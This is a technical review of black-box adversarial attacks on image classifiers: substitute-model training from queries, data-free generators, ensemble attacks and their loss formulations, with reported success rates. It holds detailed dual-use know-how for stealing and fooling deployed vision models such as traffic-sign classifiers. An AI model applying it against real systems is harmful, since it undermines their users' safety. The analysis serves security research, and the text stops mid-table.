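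The method is still in use. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) uses it as one of four test attacks. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports training substitutes for ballot-mark classifiers on 2,000 seed images and 30,000 synthetic ones, the same total that four rounds of doubling the seed set would produce.

### Untargeted results on digits and traffic signs

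For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier and returned only its labels. MetaMind reported an accuracy of 94.97% for this victim. One substitute started from 150 images in the MNIST test set, and another from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. Both went through six rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

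The first substitute reached an accuracy of 81.20% and the second 67.00%. The 6,400 queries were for the hand-drawn set; by the same formula, the 150 seeds needed 9,600. The group then altered the 10,000 MNIST test images with one-step FGSM. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the images made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second. The hand-drawn seeds rule out the possibility that the attack worked only because its seeds resembled the victim's training data. However, the permitted change was large, since 0.3 is about 77 steps on the 255 scale, nearly five times the usual limit for photographs.

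For traffic signs, the group trained its own victim on 35,000 GTSRB images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Two substitutes started from 1,000 test images and a third from 500. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the victim misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered images, while the substitutes misclassified over 98%. Six rounds of doubling turn 1,000 seeds into 64,000 queries, more than the number of images in the victim's training set, so the attack was less query-efficient here than on digits. The value of $\varepsilon$ isn't directly comparable with the one for MNIST, because the group rescaled the traffic-sign pixels by their standard deviation. GTSRB also contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, and Juuti and colleagues point out that this experiment did not keep the signs in the attacker's set separate from those in the test set.

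Attacking through a substitute can work better than using the victim's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST victim to resist FGSM by including images altered with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ in its training data. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when it used the victim's gradients and on 38.54% when it used a substitute's. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which a defence flattens the gradient around each image without moving the decision boundary far enough away. A substitute trained only on the victim's labels does not inherit the flattened gradient. When the defensive training used $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same attack through a substitute succeeded on only 1.31% of images.

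### Accuracy is a poor guide to transfer

On GTSRB, the substitute with 500 seeds had an accuracy of 60.12%, against 71.42% for the two with 1,000, yet its images transferred as well or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. Three substitutes are thin evidence for that, and their own tests on MNIST seem at first to contradict it. They trained nine architectures against a local victim and attacked it with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.4$:

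| Substitute | Number tested | Accuracy | Victim misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 1 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| Other networks with convolutional layers | 5 | 74.67–79.19% | 61.17–65.95% |
| Networks without convolutional layers | 3 | 68.99–71.25% | 43.48–54.45% |

Across all nine substitutes, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88, mostly because of differences between the rows. Among the five convolutional networks in the middle row the correlation is about −0.26, and among the three networks in the last row the most accurate one transferred worst. These groups are too small to establish a trend, but they suggest that a suitable architecture raises both accuracy and transfer, and that among suitable architectures accuracy is a poor predictor of transfer. The paper describes the effect of architecture as limited. That description fits $\varepsilon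 = 0.4$ less well than it fits the larger budgets tested, where transfer from every substitute except the copy of the victim's architecture levelled off between 72% and 80%.

Varying the step size $\lambda$ gives cleaner evidence, because the architecture stays fixed. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3%, but at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the share of images that the victim misclassified fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it fell only from 85.22% to 82.07%, so the quality of the substitute mattered more when the attacker could change the image less.

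The two measures can diverge because accuracy depends on the labels of unaltered images, while FGSM depends on the gradient around them, and two networks can agree on the labels without agreeing on the gradients. Papernot and colleagues compared gradients over the MNIST test set and found that the signs for the substitute and the victim matched more often than chance on pixels near the centre, where the digit is. The agreement grew over the rounds of training, and substitutes that transferred less well had fewer pixels where the signs often matched. Querying the victim thus seems to bring the gradients closer together, at least on digits. By contrast, the independently trained ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues compared had gradients almost at right angles to each other.

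A substitute that agrees more often with the victim can be much worse for targeted attacks. Juuti and colleagues compared several ways to create new queries on GTSRB, including Jacobian-based augmentation and a method that ignores the substitute and randomly shifts the colours of existing images. Compared with Jacobian-based augmentation, the colour shifts raised the agreement between the substitute's labels and the victim's from 0.40 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the targeted success rate fell from 59.3% to 9.5%, while the untargeted rate stayed above 98%.

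### Which wrong labels the victim gave

The 84.24% misclassification rate on MetaMind counts any wrong label. Papernot and colleagues tabulated the victim's answers in confusion matrices, which show how often images of each digit received each label. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the victim labelled most altered images "4" or "8", whatever digit they showed. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. The authors suggest that networks may assign inputs to these two classes more easily.

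An attacker who wants a 3 to be classified as an 8 can therefore use an untargeted attack with almost no extra effort, but the same attack will rarely turn the 3 into a 1. If the attacker needed each of the nine wrong digits equally often, untargeted images with a misclassification rate of 84.24% would match the target about 9% of the time, because each image receives only one label. A targeted attack can improve on this by following the gradient for the target label, but the confusion matrices don't show by how much. An average over target labels may also hide large differences between them, as the matrices show.

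The paper also tested a method that can aim at a label, based on a saliency map, which ranks pixels by their usefulness for reaching a target label $t$. The saliency of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}(x)\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|$$

provided that raising the pixel increases the score of $t$ and lowers the combined score of the other labels. Otherwise it is zero. The attacker changes the highest-ranked pixels first. Unlike FGSM, this method changes a few pixels a lot.

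In its original form, the saliency-map method stops when the substitute returns the target label. For the transfer tests, the group instead kept altering pixels until a fixed share had changed. With 7.14% of the pixels altered, the victim misclassified 14.70% of the images on average over the nine architectures, and with 28.57% altered it misclassified 55.53%. These figures include every wrong label, and the group never reported how often the victim returned the target label, so the saliency-map results are evidence about untargeted transfer only.

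Juuti and colleagues later reran the substitute training on MNIST with 100 seeds and ten rounds, and measured both untargeted and targeted attacks with changes of up to 64/255. One-step FGSM succeeded on 24.4% of untargeted attempts and 8.3% of targeted ones. The untargeted rate is close to the 22.35% that Papernot and colleagues had found at a similar budget on their local victim. Iterated FGSM raised the untargeted rate to 57.4% but the targeted rate only to 12.2%.

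The choice of queries explains part of the weakness. Juuti and colleagues showed on a toy problem with two-dimensional data that untargeted augmentation steps move towards the nearest other class and soon begin to overlap, so further queries add little information. They instead aimed each new query at a randomly chosen class and took several small steps towards it. They also searched for good training settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on seed images held out from training. With the better settings, switching from the original augmentation to random aiming raised the targeted rate from 28.3% to 32.6% on MNIST and from 59.3% to 76.3% on GTSRB. Queries near many different boundaries plausibly help because a targeted attack may need to cross any of them.

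### Replacing the seed images with a generator

Even a hundred seed images may be hard to get if the victim classifies something private or specialised. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, removed the need for them by training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The generator $G$ produces an image from a noise vector $z$, the victim $T$ labels it, and the substitute $D$ trains on the answer. Meanwhile the generator trains to find images on which the two disagree:

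$$\max_G \min_D \; d\big(T(G(z)),\, D(G(z))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the gap between the two outputs. If the victim returns only labels, $d$ is the cross-entropy loss; if it returns probabilities, $d$ is the size of the difference between the two probability vectors. The generator replaces the Jacobian step by supplying queries where the victim's answer is likely to correct the substitute.

Left to itself, such a generator may settle on images from only a few classes, and the substitute then learns little about the rest. This would be especially damaging for a targeted attack, which needs useful gradients for the target label. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the generator a separate branch for each class $n$, followed by layers that all the branches share, and added a label-control loss that penalises branch $n$ when its images do not belong to class $n$. Computing the gradient of this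 loss would require access to the victim's weights, so they use the substitute in its place:

$$L_C = \text{CE}\big(D(G(z, n)),\, n\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The replacement is poor at first, when the substitute knows nothing, and improves as the substitute approaches the victim. The generator's full loss is $e^{-d} + 0.2\,L_C$, whose first term shrinks as the disagreement grows.

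The method needs no real images, but it queries the victim with a great many synthetic ones. Zhou and colleagues set no limit on queries and trained until convergence. On MNIST, untargeted adversarial images transferred better than targeted ones under every attack they tried.

Later data-free methods differ mainly in how they train the generator without the victim's gradients. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), MAZE estimates those gradients from extra queries, and DFHL-RS reuses images near decision boundaries to reduce the number of queries when the victim returns only labels. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) instead addresses the drift in the generator's images from one round to the next. Its method trains the generator by meta-learning, so that it retains features useful across rounds and can still adapt quickly to the current substitute.

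Two recent methods avoid training a generator. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) notes that an untrained generator produces noise, which wastes thousands of early queries. It reduces this waste by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a huge collection of pictures, with its weights unchanged. The attack searches the generator's internal space for images the victim is unsure about, then queries small variations around each one. On GTSRB, with label-only answers, the substitute agreed with the victim on 55.4% of images after 2,000 queries, against 38.2% for DFME, an earlier method that trains its generator from scratch. At 100,000 queries DFME was slightly ahead, at 97.2% against 96.1%, so the pretrained generator mostly saves queries at the start. It is unclear how the search works with label-only answers, because its measure of uncertainty needs the victim's probabilities.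 The paper does not test whether adversarial images transfer to the victim.

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* does test transfer. Its method asks Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and trains the substitute on the results before sending any queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this alone gave a substitute with 80.6% accuracy. The attacker then sends some of the generated images to the victim and continues training on its labels. With 150,000 label-only queries and a budget of 8/255, the paper reports these success rates for iterated FGSM:

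| Substitute training | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 10.76% | 3.19% |
| DaST | 11.94% | 3.71% |
| Stable Diffusion images | 70.79% | 70.72% |

The paper defines success as fooling the attacked model, which leaves open whether the victim had to return the target label in a targeted attack. If it did, the near-equality in the last row would be remarkable. With one-step FGSM, the same method scored 63.54% untargeted and 15.78% targeted. The paper also gives further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to attack success. During training on the generated images, attack success peaked within the first five passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy kept rising.

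Both methods replace the attacker's seed images with the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on an enormous image collection, so they are data-free only in the sense that the attacker collects no images. They should work best when Stable Diffusion can generate images of the victim's classes. Thesia and Suthar give medical imaging as an example of a field without suitable public data, but neither method was tested on medical images.

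Transfer scores are difficult to compare between papers because different papers allow different amounts of perturbation. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), which describes a data-free attack that uses 45,000 queries, omits these scores from its comparison with earlier work for this reason.

Another way to handle the missing gradients is to train several substitutes and train the generator to produce images on which they disagree. DisGUIDE, which *FlowGuard* (2026) lists among the main data-free attacks, uses a loss based on this disagreement. The attacker holds every model in that loss, so it can compute the gradients exactly and needs the victim only to label the images.

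## Attacking several substitutes at once

Liu and colleagues found that when they made targeted images on a single network, the other networks returned the target label less than 2% of the time. They reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another, so they tried an ensemble attack, making each image against four networks together. This attack sends no queries to the victim, but the attacker must have a full copy of every substitute and compute a gradient for each one at every step.

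### The ensemble objective

Suppose the attacker holds $K$ substitutes, and substitute $k$ gives the target label $t$ the probability $p_t^{(k)}(x')$ on the altered image. The attacker looks for the image that minimises

$$-\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_t^{(k)}(x')\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to one, so the sum inside the logarithm is a weighted average of the substitutes' probabilities for the target class, which can be read as the output of one combined classifier. If four equally weighted substitutes assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 to the target class, the combined probability is 0.6 and the first term is 0.51. The first term falls to zero as the combined probability approaches one. The second term penalises distance from the original image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

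In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used equal weights and set $\lambda$ to zero, so only the step size limited how much the image changed. At each of 100 iterations, they computed a separate Adam update for each of the four networks, added the four updates and applied the sum to the image. The step size was 8 for each network, twice what they had used when attacking a single network.

Minimising this objective doesn't guarantee that every substitute returns the target label. If three of four substitutes give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the combined probability is 0.75 and the first term is 0.29, so fooling the fourth as well could lower the loss by at most that much.

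### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this objective with two alternatives. The three methods differ only in the point at which the attacker combines the substitutes' outputs:

- **Probabilities.** Average the target probabilities, then take the negative logarithm, as Liu and colleagues did.
- **Logits.** Average the raw scores, $Z(x') = \sum_k w_k Z^{(k)}(x')$, then apply one softmax and one cross-entropy loss to the result.
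- **Losses.** Compute each substitute's own loss, $J_k = -\log p_t^{(k)}(x')$, and average those.

The first and third look similar but can behave very differently when the substitutes disagree. The gradient of the probability version, leaving out the distance term, is

$$-\frac{\sum_k w_k \nabla p_t^{(k)}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_t^{(j)}}$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Substituting this gives

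$$\sum_k s_k \nabla J_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{w_k\, p_t^{(k)}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_t^{(j)}}$$

Each substitute's gradient is weighted by its share of the summed target probability. If the attacker averages losses instead, the gradient is $\sum_k w_k \nabla J_k$, with fixed weights $w_k$.

Suppose network A gives the target class a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.01, with equal ensemble weights. If the attacker averages probabilities, B's gradient gets a weight of 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If the attacker averages losses, B's gradient gets a weight of 50%. Averaging probabilities maximises their arithmetic mean, which is 0.455 here. Averaging losses maximises their geometric mean, which is 0.095 here and stays close to zero as long as any one network's probability does.

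These weights overstate the imbalance somewhat, because the gradients they multiply differ in size. Network A is already at 0.9 and has little left to gain, so its own loss responds weakly to further changes. The effect is easy to calculate if each network has only two labels, the target and one other. The table shows how fast the combined loss falls as the target's lead over the other label grows in each network:

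| What the attacker averages | Combined loss | Pull on network A | Pull on network B | B's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 10% |
| Logits | 1.46 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 50% |
| Losses | 2.36 | 0.050 | 0.495 | 91% |

Averaging probabilities mostly optimizes the attack against the network that already returns the target label, while averaging losses mostly optimizes it against the network that doesn't. Averaging logits gives both networks equal weight, but a large lead for the target in one can offset a deficit in the other. If the target's logit leads by 20 in network A and trails by 5 in network B, the average lead is 7.5, so the combined loss is almost zero even though B still doesn't return the target label. A network whose logits are on a larger scale also has more influence on the average.

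In Liu and colleagues' experiments, images made with a single network always received the target label from that network, but images made with an ensemble received it from 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the member. The group attributes this to the attack on the combined classifier having no direct supervision to fool any individual member. The weighting by probability share is one way this could happen.

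It may not be the main cause. Adam rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so a network with a small but steady weight can still contribute a full-sized step. Because the group computed a separate Adam update for each network, the shares derived above do not describe their procedure exactly. The target label was also among the five most likely labels on nearly every member, in 99% to 100% of cases. The attack evidently raised the target's score on all four networks, but another label still scored higher on some of them.

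### How the three methods compared

Dong and colleagues tested all three methods with untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They took 1,000 photographs and four networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152), held out each network in turn as the victim, and attacked the other three with equal weights and a budget of 16/255. Averaged over the four victims, the misclassification rates were:

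| Attack | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 40.1% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 57.8% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 78.8% | 75.4% | 72.6% |

Averaging logits was best in all twelve combinations of attack and victim. The attack in the last row is their own. At each step, they average the substitutes' logits, compute the gradient of the single resulting loss, and divide it by the sum of its absolute values. They then add it to a running total of earlier gradients and step along the sign of the total. The targeted version subtracts the step instead of adding it:

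$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n, t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_n, t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{n+1})$$

The attack used $\mu = 1$, which gives every earlier gradient its full weight. It won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference.

Averaging losses may have done worst because the test was untargeted. In a targeted attack, this method gives the most weight to the network that still rejects the target. In an untargeted attack, it gives the most weight to the network that is already fooled, because the attacker raises the loss for the true label, and that loss can keep rising without limit after the network is wrong. Suppose there are two labels, and one network gives the true label a probability of 0.1 while another gives it 0.99. Averaging losses gives 90 times as much weight to the first network as to the second, averaging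 probabilities gives it about 9 times as much, and averaging logits weights both equally. This order matches the ranking in the table, though the match doesn't establish the cause. It suggests that the ranking may not carry over to targeted attacks, which this comparison did not include.

*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks the three methods in the same order and explains the ranking partly by gradient strength, since averaging probabilities multiplies each gradient by a factor below one. This can matter when an attack's step length depends on the size of the gradient. Attacks that step along the sign of the gradient discard its overall size, so for them the gradient's direction must explain the ranking. The paper also points out that each network's part of the gradient depends on the other networks' outputs when the attacker averages logits or probabilities,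 but not when the attacker averages losses.

Later work still uses all three. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) presents them as the standard options, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) averages logits because the method is simple and effective.

### Why averaging gradients can help

The networks studied by Liu and colleagues had gradients almost at right angles to each other, with average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. A simple model illustrates how averaging such vectors could still be useful, though real gradients need not behave this way.

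Suppose each network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all networks share and a part that is particular to that network:

$$g_k = 0.2\, s + \sqrt{0.96}\; n_k$$

Here $s$ is a shared unit vector, and the $n_k$ are independent random unit vectors. In many thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to each other and to $s$. The cosine between any two gradients is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the top of the measured range.

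Averaging $K$ gradients leaves the shared part at 0.2, but the random parts partly cancel and shrink to $\sqrt{0.96/K}$. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.96/K}}$$

| Substitutes | Cosine with the shared direction | Cosine with an unseen network's gradient | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
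| 16 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Two gradients can therefore look almost unrelated and still share a direction that the attacker can find by averaging enough gradients. The third column shows the benefit for transfer. A small step along the average of four gradients changes an unseen network's loss about twice as much as an equal step along a single gradient. The gain levels off because even a perfect estimate of $s$ would have a cosine of only 0.2 with the victim's gradient.

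The figures depend on the size of the shared part. If the cosine between networks were 0.02, which is more typical of the measured values, four substitutes would bring the cosine with the shared direction to 0.27 and sixteen would bring it to 0.50. The model also assumes that the random parts are independent. Three ResNets probably share features that other networks lack, and averaging would preserve those along with the useful ones. Equal weights also matter, because the average cancels very little noise if one network supplies nearly all of the combined gradient.

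*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different group, used ensembles of up to 64 substitutes and found that with common methods the average gradient shrank towards zero as the number of networks grew. In the model above, the average gradient also shrinks, but its length never falls below 0.2. A fall almost to zero suggests that the shared part is much smaller, at least at the points reached after ten steps of the attack, where the group measured the gradient.

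Dong and colleagues explain the same benefit by comparing an adversarial image to a trained model, with the substitutes as its training examples. An image made on one network overfits to that network, much as a classifier trained on very few examples overfits to them. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* makes the comparison precise for untargeted attacks. It measures how far the attacker's image falls short of the highest average loss that any image within the budget could reach over the whole population of possible networks. This shortfall is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the average loss on the substitutes and the average loss on the population. Making the substitutes more representative of the population lowers that limit.

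The scaling study derives a corresponding result for targeted attacks. If the attacker draws $K$ substitutes independently from the population that also contains the victim, the distance between the image found and the ideal image shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and the gap between their losses roughly as $1/K$. The study acknowledges that public ImageNet networks are not strictly independent draws. Even when the average loss over the population is low, some networks in it may not return the target label.

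Neither the simple model nor the sampling argument explains why targeted attacks should gain more from several substitutes than untargeted attacks do. Untargeted attacks plausibly had less room to improve, since images made on a single network already fooled the others about 80% of the time. A targeted image also has to land inside a region that is small on the unseen network, so a poor direction is more likely to make it fail.

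### Results on a network left out of the ensemble

Liu and colleagues used the same five networks and 100 photographs as in their single-network tests. They held out each network in turn and used the other four to make adversarial images. Each row of the table shows one of these runs.

| Victim | Targeted: matching rate on the four substitutes | Targeted: matching rate on the victim | Targeted: target among the victim's top five | Untargeted: accuracy left on the victim |
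|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70–97% | 38% | 87% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 69–98% | 43% | 88% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–99% | 46% | 86% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 63–78% | 24% | 51% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 83–99% | 11% | 32% | 5% |

Targeted images made with the ensemble had an average matching rate of 32% on the victim, while those made with a single network never exceeded 4% on any victim. The victim classified almost none of the ensemble's untargeted images correctly. The ensemble greatly narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted success, but the untargeted rate was still at least twice the targeted rate on every victim.

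The three ResNets were the easiest to attack, probably because each had two other ResNets among its substitutes. Three of the four substitutes for GoogLeNet were ResNets, and none of the four resembled it closely. The attack often came close without succeeding. On the ResNets, the target label was among the five most likely labels for 86% to 88% of images (top-five column), about twice the share for which it ranked first.

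GoogLeNet also seems to have been hard to fool when it was one of the substitutes. It assigned the target label to 63% to 77% of the images, and the ResNets did so for 68% to 84%. When GoogLeNet was left out, the ResNets' rates rose to between 83% and 90%. The same small change has to fool every substitute, so including one that is hard to fool can make the attack less successful on the others.

One-step targeted attacks still failed when they used several networks. With a single step along the combined gradient or its sign, the matching rate was 0% or 1% on every network, including the four that supplied the gradient. The earlier explanation still applies, since one step explores only a single line, and few labels occur along it. One-step untargeted attacks did transfer, reducing the victim's accuracy to between 19% and 26%, but the substitutes still classified some of the images correctly.

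The group suggests that a successful one-step attack may need a large change because the combined gradient is almost perpendicular to each network's own gradient. For four networks, this overstates the problem. The average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length makes an angle of 60° with each of them, so a small step along it changes each network's loss half as much as an equal step along that network's own gradient. This inefficiency grows with the number of substitutes, but with four networks, 100 iterations were evidently enough to make up for it.

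### How much of the gain comes from larger changes

The targeted ensemble images had an average RMSD of about 30 to 31 on the 255 scale, compared with about 23 for the single-network images. Larger steps probably caused the difference, since the ensemble attack added up four updates at each iteration. The victim models may therefore have responded to the extra distortion and not to the ensemble.

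Liu and colleagues have good evidence that larger distortion doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. When they raised the RMSD of single-network images to about 31, the matching rate on other networks stayed between 0% and 5%. Using four substitutes instead of one, at nearly the same distortion, raised the rate to between 11% and 46%. The evidence is even clearer for untargeted attacks, where the ensemble images transferred better than the single-network ones despite having a smaller RMSD, about 17 compared with 23.

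These tests show that distortion alone was not enough. They don't show how well the targeted ensemble would have worked with less distortion, because there is no matching run at an RMSD of 23 or below. The changes also went well beyond the usual limit of 16/255, so the 11% to 46% range applies to fairly visible changes, and the same method would probably do worse under that limit.

The sample was also small. With 100 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 6% to 19% on GoogLeNet and about 37% to 56% on ResNet-50. The differences among the three ResNets could easily be due to chance, but the increase over single networks is too large for that and appeared on all five victims.

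Dong and colleagues also tested targeted ensembles, using 1,000 photographs and six substitutes. They too allowed large changes, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 48/255, three times the one in their untargeted tests. When the held-out network was an ordinary one, the attack with averaged logits and momentum made it return the target label for 11.4% to 17.6% of images. Without momentum, the range was 3.3% to 9.0%. Both attacks succeeded on the six substitutes more than 99% of the time, so near-perfect success on several substitutes does not guarantee transfer either.

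Three of their seven networks had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which defends a network by also training it on images altered to fool other networks. The success rate of targeted attacks on these three fell below 1%, while untargeted attacks fooled them 23.3% to 40.3% of the time with only a third of the budget. Against these networks, the substitute ensemble left the gap between targeted and untargeted success rates almost as wide as Liu and colleagues had found with single substitutes.

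More recent attacks do considerably better with the same design. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024), the attacker averages the logits of four networks and holds out a fifth. The paper's best method fooled the held-out network on more than 95% of images on average and produced the target label on about 57%. Part of the improvement comes from how the attack transforms the image, but the loss also matters. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that ordinary cross-entropy remained weak for targeted transfer to a victim of dissimilar architecture, even with three equally weighted substitutes. The choice and weighting of the substitutes can also matter.

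### The test on Clarifai.com

Liu and colleagues also sent the targeted images from one of their ensemble runs, the one without ResNet-152, to Clarifai.com. They compared the answers with those for the images made on VGG-16 alone:

| Images made on | Average RMSD | Labels unrelated to the true content | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

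The group again judged by eye which labels were close to the target, and some cases are convincing. A photograph of rose hips altered towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". A pug altered towards "sea lion" received "sea seal" and "ocean". Other cases depend more on who is judging. A viaduct altered towards "window screen" received "window" and "wall", and a head of broccoli altered towards "hamster" received "animal", but also "bird".

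Clarifai returns several labels for each image, so each image has several chances to get a close label, while the matching rate on ImageNet counts only the top label. The 18% therefore reflects a looser standard and is not directly comparable to the 11% to 46%. Many of the Clarifai labels shown also include words such as "print", "illustration" and "texture", which suggests that the service was partly responding to the look of the perturbation.

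The group scored both sets by eye, so comparing the two rows is more informative than either figure alone. The confidence intervals for 2% and 18% are roughly 1% to 7% and 12% to 27%, so they don't overlap. Extra distortion could account for some of the rise in unrelated labels from 57% to 76%. It is less likely to explain the rise in labels close to the target, because extra distortion without an ensemble had not moved images towards their targets on the ImageNet networks.

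## Training several substitutes on one query budget

Liu and colleagues could attack four networks at once because they already held copies of all of them. An attacker who has to train substitutes from a victim's answers can use one set of queries for all of them. In *Boosting Targeted Black-Box Attacks via Ensemble Substitute Training and Linear Augmentation* (2019), Gao, Tan and colleagues trained five substitutes this way and then attacked several of them together. They report targeted success rates of 97.7% on MNIST and 92.78% on GTSRB.

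### Linear augmentation

The group began with the Jacobian method of Papernot and colleagues, which makes each round's new images from every image collected so far, including those it made in the previous round. After a few rounds, people could no longer recognise the results. Gao and colleagues suspected that such images waste queries and make the substitute less accurate, so their own method, linear augmentation, always returns to the seed images:

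$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \tilde{F}(x, \theta_\rho)) : x \in S_0\}$$

Here $S_0$ is the set of seeds, $\theta_\rho$ stands for the substitute's weights after round $\rho$, and $\lambda$ is the step size.

Suppose a pixel is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the gradient keeps the same sign, six rounds of the Jacobian method can move the pixel to 0.9. Linear augmentation always keeps it between 0.2 and 0.4. The group chose a much larger step, 0.4, after several tests, so a single step can still change an image a great deal. Two images made from the same seed in different rounds differ only at pixels where retraining has flipped the sign of the gradient. Once the substitute stops changing, a new round mostly repeats old queries.

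Each round uses one query per seed. With 600 MNIST seeds, the attacker queries the seeds and then seven augmented sets, for a total of 4,800 queries over eight rounds. Doubling the set seven times would take 76,800. However, Papernot and colleagues had already used reservoir sampling to limit the growth to a fixed number of queries per round. Unlike their method, linear augmentation keeps every query within one step of a real image.

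The substitutes are also trained on the victim's full probability vector instead of its label alone. If a digit is badly blurred, the victim may give its top label a probability of only 0.1 to 0.5. Training on the full vector teaches a substitute to reproduce that uncertainty, whereas the label alone would teach it to be certain.

Juuti and colleagues separately measured the benefit of receiving probabilities instead of labels, using 50 seeds per class and no synthetic images. Probabilities raised targeted success from 16% to 20% on MNIST and from 25% to 35% on GTSRB, even though the substitute's agreement with the victim rose by no more than three percentage points.

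### Sharing the queries

Once the victim has labelled an image, the attacker can train any number of substitutes on the answer. The cost grows only if each substitute chooses its own new images. Five substitutes that shared the 600 seeds but chose separately for seven rounds would need 600 + 5 × 4,200 = 21,600 queries. Gao and colleagues had the substitutes choose together, by adding up their gradients:

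$$S_{\rho+1} = \Big\{x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i \nabla_x \tilde{F}_i(x, \theta_{i,\rho})\Big) : x \in S_0\Big\}$$

The weights $\omega_i$ were all $1/N$, because the group had no reason to favour any architecture. If two substitutes have derivatives of 0.03 and −0.01 at a pixel, the sum is positive and the pixel value rises. A substitute that is nearly certain about an image usually has a small gradient for that image, so the less certain substitutes mostly determine the direction.

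The full procedure, which the paper gives as Algorithm 1, runs as follows:

1. Choose the seeds, the substitutes' architectures, the step size and the number of rounds.
2. Send the current set of images to the victim and record its probability vectors.
3. Train every substitute on the same images and vectors.
4. Make one new image from each seed with the summed gradient, and let these images become the current set.
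5. Return to step 2. In the last round, stop after step 3, so that no query goes unused.

The attacker then runs the C&W attack with $\kappa = 10$ on the trained substitutes. Altering further images takes no more queries.

### What the formulas leave open

Anyone reproducing this method has to guess at several details. The augmentation formula takes the gradient of the substitute's output, but the output is a vector with one probability per class, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. Summing the probabilities would not work, because they always add up to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The group may have used the probability of the victim's label or the loss for that label, but these move the image in opposite directions. Their explanation that the step goes towards "maximizing the complexity" of the training set doesn't make clear which they used.

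The printed sum over substitutes also lacks an index on the network and its weights, so taken literally it adds the same gradient $N$ times. The version above includes the index that the surrounding text implies.

It is also unclear whether earlier queries stay in the training set. The Jacobian rule adds new images to the old set, but the linear rule replaces the old set, and Algorithm 1 trains only on the current set. If earlier images are dropped, each round trains on 600 images even after the attacker has queried 4,800. Dropping them would matter less if each round continued from the previous round's weights, but the algorithm doesn't specify whether it does.

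Gao and colleagues write the C&W formula with the victim's probabilities, but the attacker can't differentiate the victim. The difference between two probabilities also never exceeds 1, so no image could reach a confidence margin of 10. They presumably used logits, as Carlini and Wagner did, and took them from the substitutes. They don't explain how the attack combines the logits of several substitutes, or whether an image must fool all of them to count as a success on the substitutes.

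### How accurate the substitutes became

The victims classified 98.93% of MNIST test images and 96.27% of GTSRB test images correctly. Five small convolutional networks served as substitutes, with 600 seeds for MNIST and 300 for GTSRB. Their accuracy rose with the number of queries:

| Queries | MNIST: mean (range) | GTSRB: mean (range) |
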